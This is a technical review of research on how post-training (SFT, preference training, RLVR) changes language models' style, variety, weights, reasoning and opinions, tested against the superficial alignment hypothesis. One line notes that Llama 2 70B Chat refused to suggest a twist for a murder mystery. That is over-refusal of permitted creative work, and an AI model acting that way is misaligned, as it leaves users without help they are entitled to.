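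The method worked less well with Llama 3, whose post-training was also meant to strengthen maths, coding and reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 39.7% and the small tuned model scored 73.3%. Together they scored 68.5%, so adding the large base model made the small tuned one worse. Fei and colleagues point out that the small tuned model also beat the large base model on harder competition problems, by 51.9% to 41.4%, even though the base model had worked examples in its prompt. Unfamiliarity with the expected format therefore doesn't fully explain the base model's lower scores.

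### Three examples in a prompt

If post-training mostly teaches a style, a prompt might supply that style instead. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL. It is about 1,000 tokens long and contains general instructions adapted from Llama 2 Chat and three sample questions with answers. The sample answers engage with the question, use numbered points where suitable and end with a summary. In one example, a user wants to torture a friend for stealing money, and the answer offers comfort, explains the ethical problem and makes constructive suggestions.

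GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful ones. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and the average covers six qualities, including the two shown here:

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with a plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model with ordinary examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model with URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
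| Base model with URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Chat version (SFT and RLHF) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Ordinary examples helped only a little, so most of the gain came from URIAL's style and instructions. With stronger base models, URIAL beat the tuned versions, scoring 4.63 with Mistral 7B, against 4.44 for the SFT version, and 4.74 with Llama 2 70B, against 4.67 for the chat version. The prompted models also avoided some side effects of tuning. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. The tuned Mistral model denied that Facebook had changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name.

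URIAL isn't independent of RLHF, though. Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on ChatGPT and similar models, and they suspected that those models use so many lists because their reward models had learned that people like them. A base model can therefore copy this style from three examples, but the style itself may have come from RLHF. Recent base models may also be better at copying it, because their developers may have trained them on text written by chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) makes this point about Llama and Mistral, the two families that Lin and colleagues used.

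Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores a model out of 10 on a question and then on a follow-up:

| Base model | First question: URIAL | First question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
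| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat post-training on the first question only with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, which Lin and colleagues had also tested. The gap in this table is wider for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 than for the older open models, although Lin and colleagues had suggested that SFT and RLHF might matter less when the base model is strong. Better post-training may explain the wider gap. GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt had also lost to InstructGPT.

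Part of the weakness on follow-ups came from the prompt, whose examples contained only one question each. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two questions, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned model's 7.73. Adding single-question examples improved the score on first questions, but only up to about 10 to 30 examples.

Much of URIAL's success depended on how Lin and colleagues sampled the answers. They always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, whereas the tuned model did about equally well with all of them. Post-training had made good answers the usual result even when sampling was fairly random, as reweighting the base model's existing answers would. This matters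 to users because they see one sample rather than the model's best.

Chat tests also don't show how well these substitutes answer questions that have a right answer. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested both substitutes on Llama 2 and added a third, in which they trained only the base model's output layer to imitate the chat model. This layer turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. They counted whatever it could learn as superficial, because training it leaves the rest of the network's processing unchanged.

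| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K maths | TruthfulQA | Harm score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| SFT on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| New output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

The output layer recovered all of the safety gain. Averaged over this model and a 13-billion-parameter one, it recovered 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In one maths answer, the altered model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and worked out three amounts correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Neither LIMA's examples nor URIAL improved this model's maths much. LIMA's examples also made it more harmful than the base model, perhaps because they taught it to comply with requests and contained few refusals.

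Chen and colleagues define "superficial" broadly. The output layer of this model has about 131 million weights, which is a lot for a change of style. The new layer also learned from the outputs of the chat model, which had already been through RLHF. The experiment therefore shows where in the network a change can be stored, but not how to avoid RLHF.

### Style and reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA's kind of test mostly rewards style. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models by SFT on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

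P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.6. The law can't hold forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But over the range tested, accuracy didn't show the early plateau that Zhou and colleagues had found for helpfulness.

To find out what was improving, they had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples. The hypothesis therefore describes formatting well but not the improvement on these tasks.

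They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-style model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the maths-trained model scored 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the same judging prompt as in the LIMA tests, preferred the LIMA-style model's answers 84% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a plain correct one. Judges don't always make this mistake, since GPT-4o mostly preferred the more accurate model on the comparison's other task, which used multi-step questions. Still, LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 doesn't establish how often its answers were correct.

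Another experiment tested how well a model can use new knowledge. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote questions that required combining each event with another fact. With the event stated in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of these correctly. A copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts answered 71% correctly when given the same information.

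That could mean SFT taught the model to reason, or to apply reasoning it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. Their results are strong evidence that post-training can do more than change style, but they tested only SFT and left RLHF to future work, so the results aren't evidence that RLHF can.

### Elicitation without the word "superficial"

Lambert, who sees post-training as elicitation, thinks calling it superficial teaches people the wrong lesson. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025), he compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. Most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. Similarly, developers can improve a model a great deal while keeping mostly the same base.

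With OLMoE, the average score on the developers' post-training tests rose from 35 to 48 between two releases that shared most of their pretraining. Both releases had already gone through post-training, so the 13 points came from doing it better. If post-training were only a thin layer of style, there shouldn't have been so much left to gain. But post-training here includes the high-quality data at the end of pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. Without a breakdown of how much each contributed, the gain is an example of what post-training can add and doesn't measure the effect of RLHF.

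He agrees with Zhou and colleagues that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests. He thinks these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its chat models on LIMA's data alone.

The elicitation account is hard to test, as he partly concedes, because when a model does something new after training, it is difficult to tell whether the ability was already there. He thinks it is often safer to assume that it was, but one could say that about nearly any ability when the base model was trained on trillions of tokens. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the type of training doesn't determine whether an ability was elicited or created. SFT on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced on its own, while reinforcement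 learning with a strong penalty for moving away from the base model may only amplify what that model already did.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a model already has the parts of a skill or is learning it from scratch, by measuring how much general information the model absorbs as its training examples increase. A model that already has the parts should absorb less from each further example, while one learning from scratch should absorb more at first, as it builds the concepts it needs.

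### Measuring superficiality by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the two sides disagree partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace both terms with a quantity they call task complexity:

C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score on the task, given access to the model

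The program can contain anything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, some training examples or extra weights. Its length is measured in bits, not counting standard software libraries. If a task needs a very long program without the model but only a short one with it, most of the information needed for the task is already in the model. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful, complex tasks have short programs once a pretrained model is available.

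This puts LIMA and URIAL on the same scale, since a training set and a prompt are both parts of a program. The researchers tried prompts, small training sets and added weights of many sizes on three open base models. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among medium-length ones and added weights among the longest.

Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of an ordinary image, raised it to 78.4%. For comparison, the human rankings behind InstructGPT held at most about 76 kilobytes.

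Other scores required far longer programs. After pretraining, SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, enough to replace every weight. After the developers' post-training, SmolLM3 scored up to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved its score. Post-training therefore cut the program length needed for a good score by a factor of millions, though pretraining had already made such a score reachable.

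Supporters of the hypothesis can argue that 545 bytes is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so OLMo 3 must have learned nearly all it needed in pretraining. Critics can point out that SmolLM3 scored much lower before post-training, even with a program millions of times longer than the one it needed afterwards. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and Lambert by including the target score in the definition. A task can be superficial at 70% but not at 90%, because the last improvements may take much more information than the first.

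All of these lengths are upper limits, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. The limits can be loose. For SmolLM3, a program that contained the post-trained weights would also be about 6 gigabytes long, but it would score 82.8% rather than 58.4%. The post-training data for both models included training questions from GSM8K, which may explain part of the improvement. The comparison covers the developers' full post-training recipes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences.

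The definition also leaves out the work of finding the program. A four-digit combination takes only about 13 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may need 10,000 tries to open the lock. The researchers found their short programs by using training data with correct answers and trying many settings for each method. A user can usually just ask a post-trained model the question, but with a base model they would have to find and supply the right 545 bytes for each kind of task.

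## Measuring the change in outputs and weights

Post-training makes a model's answers much less varied, and SFT often causes more of that loss than preference training does. Reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the tokens a model would choose, and a minority of its weights. These figures are weaker evidence that RLHF is a thin layer than they may seem, because a small change on these measures can still have a large effect. In one experiment, swapping about 8% of a base model's tokens raised its score on competition maths from 8% to 44%.

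### How many ways an answer can continue

One way to measure variety is to count how many tokens a model treats as plausible at each step. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the branching factor for this:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. A model that gives four tokens equal probability has a branching factor of 4. If it gives one of them a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the branching factor is about 1.2, even though all four tokens are still possible. The effective number of different N-token texts is the branching factor to the power of N.

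Yang and colleagues took 50 samples per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks ranging from exam questions to short stories. The branching factor was typically two to five times as high in the base models as in the tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where post-training could cut the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. Post-training affected the branching factor much more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

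Answer length could distort this comparison, because the branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer. It falls in base models too, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and post-trained models. They concluded that generating text itself narrows a model's options, and that post-training separately lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

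Tuned models have fewer plausible tokens to choose from, which helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found in chat tests that these models depend less on the sampling settings. The next table gives accuracy on MMLU's science and maths questions under cautious and loose settings. The cautious setting favours likely tokens and excludes the least likely ones, while the loose setting samples from the model's full distribution.

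| Model | Cautious sampling | Loose sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

With cautious sampling, the two 70-billion-parameter models scored about the same, much as GPT-4 did on exams before and after post-training. With loose sampling, the tuned model scored 12 points higher. Tuning only partly protects a model from the effects of loose sampling, though. Yang and colleagues say that tuned models typically lose less than 10% of their score, but the tuned 8-billion-parameter model lost 20%.

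The gap in branching factor also depends on the task and the sampling settings. On these questions, with restrictive sampling, the branching factor was 1.31 for the larger base model and 1.28 for its tuned version. The "two to five times" figure comes from looser sampling, which lets the base model's output vary more.

### Which stage makes answers less varied

Yang and colleagues cite studies going back to 2022 that found models give less varied answers after post-training. The study closest to their own, a systematic study of RLHF by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, compared samples from the same model with one another. The branching factor instead measures the loss of variety at each token, which makes the loss easier to follow from one training stage to the next.

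Yang and colleagues did this with the published stages of OLMo 2. When the models wrote short stories, the branching factor fell by these amounts:

| Model | Fall from SFT | Fall from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT contributed more to the sameness of outputs in the smaller model, and DPO contributed more in the larger one. With only two models, we can't tell whether size or some difference in the training explains the reversal. But the results do show that we can't attribute all of a chatbot's sameness to either SFT or preference training alone.

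Yang and colleagues also tested a public set of models that includes a version trained with PPO. SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to about 2.17. SFT therefore caused about 87% of the total fall in entropy, which is the logarithm of the branching factor.

The remaining 13% still adds up over a whole story. Going from 2.35 to 2.17 removes only 0.08 nats of entropy per token, but over 200 tokens that makes 16 nats, which divides the effective number of stories by about eight million. SFT divided it by far more, about 10⁴⁷. Many of the lost stories would have differed only in wording, so we can't tell from these factors how many distinct plots disappeared.

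In the same set of models, iterative DPO kept some of the variety that ordinary DPO lost. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers, while ordinary DPO trains on one fixed set. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fresh answers expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set would miss, but they didn't test this explanation.

In a newer model, preference training didn't seem to reduce variety. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines the different ways models begin solving maths problems. In OLMo 3 7B, the variety of first calculations stayed close to its SFT level through DPO and RLVR, while single-attempt accuracy rose. On one problem, the model worked backwards from the result in one sample after SFT, eight after DPO and six after RLVR. A Qwen model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR lost this approach, using it in 10 of 59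 correct solutions before RLVR and in none of 64 afterwards.

This result is compatible with the OLMo 2 figures because the branching factor measures variety in tokens, not in approaches to a problem. A model's wording can become more predictable while the model keeps several ways of solving a problem. Someone who wants ten different story ideas would care more about the variety of approaches than about the wording.

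SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that three versions of a Qwen maths model trained by SFT on worked reasoning had a higher branching factor than the base model, by a related measure, but a version with further reinforcement learning did not. Perhaps a long worked solution contains more real choices than a helpful reply, which tends to open in one of a few standard ways.

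Yang and colleagues think those standard openings explain much of the narrowing. They argue that post-training makes a model more likely to open with words such as "Sure", after which even the base model has few plausible continuations. To test this, they repeated the nudging experiment, in which a small tuned model supplies a word whenever a large base model gives no word a high probability. Most of the insertions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. So the base model's continuations were already narrow after such openings, and post-training made the model use those openings by default.

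Sampling more randomly from a tuned model doesn't fully restore the variety it has lost, because quality falls as variety rises. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes a system that switches between a base model and its tuned version from token to token. It achieved a better combination of variety and quality than either model alone. The base model therefore still had useful variety that the tuned model could no longer offer without losing quality.

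### How many tokens change

Researchers can also count the positions at which training changes a model's preferred token. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied the method of the 2023 token comparison to SFT and to GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows where the trained model's chosen tokens had ranked in the starting model:

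| Rank in the starting model | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Second or third | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Fourth or lower ("shifted") | 5.5% | 0.2% |

At these rates, a 1,000-token answer contains about 55 shifted tokens after SFT and about two after GRPO. Yet GRPO improved the models more on most measures. For Qwen3 8B, the average score on six tests of general reasoning rose from 60.2% to 61.7% with SFT and to 63.8% with GRPO.

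Many of the words that SFT shifted, such as "requested" and "allowed", came from the phrasing of the training problems. Zhang and colleagues infer that part of what SFT learned was the style of the training data. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because SFT also used a learning rate five times as high and a different mix of data. The GRPO runs don't measure RLHF either, because they applied RLVR to already post-trained models.

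*Sparse but Critical* provides better evidence of what the changed tokens do because its experiments swapped them. The Qwen team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by RLVR. Token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions with SimpleRL, a restrictive recipe, and at more than 83% with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. SFT changed probabilities at many more positions.

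The team then let one model write and, wherever the two models strongly disagreed, took the next token from the other. The scores are for AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems:

| Model that wrote most of the text | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.9%, from SimpleRL | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| Base | 7.8%, from DAPO | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| SimpleRL | 5.0%, from the base | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
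| DAPO | 10.1%, from the base | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

For SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per answer was enough to produce all of the gain, and replacing about 29 was enough to remove it. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have thought them interchangeable with SimpleRL's, but they still made the solution go wrong. Accuracy changed gradually as the team allowed more replacements, so the gain came from many small decisions rather than a single word.

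Even where the models' predictions differed strongly, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. RLVR mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model, as we would expect from the reweighting formula.

However, these small shifts come from the common reinforcement learning recipes, and a different training signal can produce larger ones. *Rebellious Student* (2026) finds the same pattern with GRPO, which kept about 80% of the base model's leading candidates at the positions it changed most. Another method, RLRT, kept only about half of the top 20. RLRT also turned tokens with less than a one-in-1,000 chance under the base model into the first choice more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

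A comparable experiment on RLHF would swap tokens between an SFT model and the same model after preference training. Researchers would need to score the answers on helpfulness or honesty as well as maths, since RLHF mainly trains for qualities that they can't check against an answer key.

### What a new output layer can learn

Chen and colleagues measured how deep the change goes in another way, by retraining the base model's output layer to imitate Llama 2's chat version. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can learn by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it relates the tokens in a text to one another. They trained the layer to minimise the KL divergence between the chat model's token probabilities and those of the altered base model. They used the chat model's outputs instead of new examples so that the layer couldn't learn anything the chat model hadn't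 learned.

The new layer recovered all of the chat model's gain on toxicity, as it had on safety. On prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.77 for toxicity, while the chat model and the altered base model both scored zero. A shallow change may pass these tests fairly easily, because a refusal gets the safest possible score even when it reflects little understanding of the request, and a few opening words are often enough to start one.

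The results at different positions in the reply fit this explanation. The base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed almost all of that difference. It worked less well later in the reply, where the model had to work something out. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that most of what alignment changes is at the beginning of an answer, and that most of this change is superficial.

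The superficial share also varied with the size of the model. For truthfulness, the new layer recovered 94% of the chat model's gain at 7 billion parameters but only 67% at 13 billion. For maths, it recovered 53% at 7 billion and 62% at 13 billion. So we can't say that a fixed percentage of alignment is superficial. The chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show which one produced the deeper part.

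Some safety behaviour is shallow enough for later training to remove. Chen and colleagues recovered 88% of the alignment effects in a model that had lost such behaviour by reattaching the extracted layer.

### How many weights change

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning and found that only 5% to 30% of their weights had changed. The study covered seven algorithms, including PPO and DPO, so its result applies to preference optimisation more directly than the token-swapping experiment does.

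Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes far more of a model's weights than reinforcement learning does. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SFT left only about 5% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 70% to 95% unchanged.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% is still 350 million weights. The changed weights were spread across the layers, with some in nearly every matrix in the network. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the change to each matrix was almost full-rank, meaning it affected the matrix in nearly as many independent directions as possible. Training runs that differed in their data, algorithm or random starting point changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would explain.

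Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so sparse mainly because of the training text. Reinforcement learning mostly trains a model on answers it could easily have written itself, so there is less to correct than when SFT trains it on someone else's writing. They found that the KL penalty, the more obvious explanation, had little effect.

Training may also affect more of the network than the figure of 5% to 30% suggests. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight's value, so a weight can look unchanged after many small updates. *The Path Not Taken*, which studies RLVR, calls the sparsity a "surface artifact" and explains it by arguing that the pretrained model's structure steers updates towards particular regions of the network, whatever the data or training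 recipe.

A different way to measure the size of a change is to limit how many numbers the training can adjust. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduces a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W as follows:

new W = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in the original matrix, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many matrices can share these numbers, so the whole update can be as small as a single number.

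The researchers used this method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K. They trained it once by reinforcement learning with GRPO and once by SFT:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. This fits the paper's argument that demonstrations mix useful details with irrelevant ones.

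Part of the 15-point gain from 76% may come from the prompt or the format of the answers. The same paper also gives a starting score of 88.2% for this model, taken from another team's experiments. From there, training 13 parameters on harder problems raised the GSM8K score to only 91.8%. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. The model's score rose from 3.3% to 16.0% on AIME 2024 and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC 2023, another competition. Averaged over six tests, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

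The method worked less well on Llama models, which hardly improved with fewer than five trained parameters. The researchers note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. The researchers used RLVR on a model that had already been through post-training, and they tested only maths, so the result bears on RLHF only by analogy. A preference for politeness might also fit into 13 numbers, but the experiment doesn't show that.

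TinyLoRA's updates are small in almost the opposite way from those that Mukherjee and colleagues found in ordinary reinforcement learning. TinyLoRA trains very few parameters, but each one shifts nearly all the weights in a matrix together, in only a few directions. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed a minority of the weights, but in nearly every direction. The claim that reinforcement learning "barely changes the weights" therefore means little unless it specifies what was measured.

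### Why a small change can have a large effect

Small differences at each step can add up to decide whether a solution is right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. If training raises the success rate at each step to 99%, the model solves 82% of such problems. A step-by-step comparison would show the two models agreeing nearly always, even though one is much more reliable over a whole problem.

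A small change in probabilities can also reverse a model's answer. If a model gives "Yes" a 51% probability and "No" 49%, and always picks the likelier token, then moving two percentage points from "Yes" to "No" changes its answer every time. The KL divergence between the two distributions is less than a thousandth of a nat. Most tokens in an answer aren't so close in probability to their alternatives, so training can leave them unchanged and still change the outcome.

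Conversely, a large change in the weights can have no effect on the output. Reordering the units inside a network's hidden layers, and moving their connections with them, would give nearly every weight in those layers a new value but leave the model's output exactly the same. The share of weights that changed can therefore overstate or understate how much the model's behaviour changed.

Defenders of the cherry comparison can fairly say that such small edits work only because pretraining has already built almost everything they act on. TinyLoRA supports this, because changing its 13 numbers improved larger models more than smaller ones. The same edit to an untrained network would achieve nothing. But this argument is about where the ability came from, and it leaves open whether the model uses it.

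The argument so far shows only that a small change can have a large effect, but many small changes have no noticeable effect. Evidence that RLHF has a large effect has to come from comparisons of behaviour, such as InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model.

The size of the change is also a separate question from whether RLHF is a removable layer. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that SFT and RLHF rewrite the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the common picture of RLHF as a mask or filter over a neutral model is wrong. Lin adds that the base model isn't neutral either, because its pretraining text had biases and omissions. Lin recommends comparing the base and tuned versions with any external filters held constant, so that the filters' effects aren't attributed to training.

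Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes reach nearly every matrix, which supports Lin's point about where ordinary RLHF stores what the model learns. But developers can also run RLHF with LoRA, as Zhu and colleagues did, which puts the changes in added parameters that anyone with the files can remove. The model's behaviour could change just as much either way. Whether a change can be removed depends partly on how the developer chose to store it, so it isn't a good test of how deep the change goes.

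Lin's own example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, falls between the two pictures. In the official app, separate filters interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and post-training has also built some of the censorship into the weights. Because DeepSeek published the weights, other groups could retrain or edit them to remove much of that censorship. The resulting versions answer the political questions and still do about as well on standard tests.

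## Which training stage sets a model's opinions and character

In experiments that separate the stages, SFT moves a model's opinions quickly and standard preference training usually moves them less, partly because the two answers in a preference pair seldom disagree on political or moral questions. When the answers do disagree, or when a developer changes the reward, preference training can change a model's character a lot, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Pretraining supplies the characters that later training draws on, but a small number of later examples can override what the model learned in pretraining.

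### Tracking opinions through SFT and preference training

Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout post-training and asked every copy the same 550 questions. They took the questions from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots, removing the purely factual ones and keeping 50 on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model wrote five answers per question, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

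The experiments started with four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SFT used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, nearly all within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point but the supportive share by 15.

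The models had picked up the slant of their training data. In WildChat, 72% of the examples related to the test topics were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Developers mostly use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so developers can give a model opinions without meaning to.

The researchers then trained the SFT models on two public preference datasets, using PPO, DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version, and it largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. With one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, the neutral share changed by these amounts:

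| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 points | −13 points | −10 points |
| Immigration | −10 points | −12 points | −17 points |
| Climate change | −18 points | −10 points | −24 points |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal or no drift. That description seems too strong for climate change, where SimPO's shift was more than half as large as the 38-point effect of SFT on immigration. PPO and SimPO mostly turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO mostly turned them into opposing ones on immigration and climate change. None of these shifts was as large as the largest one from SFT.

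To explain the smaller effect, the researchers estimated the stance of the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets. The two answers in a pair usually took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or writing style, so the pairs provided little signal for changing the model's stance.

They tested this explanation with pairs of answers that did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the data and always rejected in the other. When the data favoured support for immigration, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition.

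Under the reweighting formula, a stance is harder to promote if the pretrained model rarely takes it. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by nine. A model that took that stance 60% of the time would then take it 93% of the time, but a model that took it 10% of the time would take it only 50% of the time.

PPO, the algorithm used in classic RLHF, hardly moved the model's stance on immigration even with the contrasting pairs. Support changed by 0 points in one version and 2 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty and found larger shifts when they weakened it. Their result therefore applies to PPO at a particular penalty strength and doesn't show that RLHF can't change opinions.

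The opinions a model learns in SFT are also hard to trace to their source. WildChat's answers were neutral because GPT-3.5 wrote them, and OpenAI had trained its chat models with RLHF. If RLHF made GPT-3.5 neutral, SFT on WildChat passed an effect of RLHF on to a new model. In an experiment that compares only the stages of the new model's training, that effect will appear to come from SFT.

### Five orders of training

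In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the data more tightly. They took multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and kept those on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built 11 versions of the training data, raising the share of answers that matched one group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

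They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths:

- SFT alone
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then GRPO
- SFT, then DPO, then GRPO
- SFT, then GRPO, then DPO

All five paths exaggerated the imbalance in the data. If 70% of the examples matched the Democratic answer, the trained model gave the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time on those questions. The exaggeration was strongest when training ended with SFT or DPO and weakest when it ended with GRPO. Having the models reason before answering brought their answers closer to the mix in the data. The training also shifted answers to survey questions it hadn't covered, but by less.

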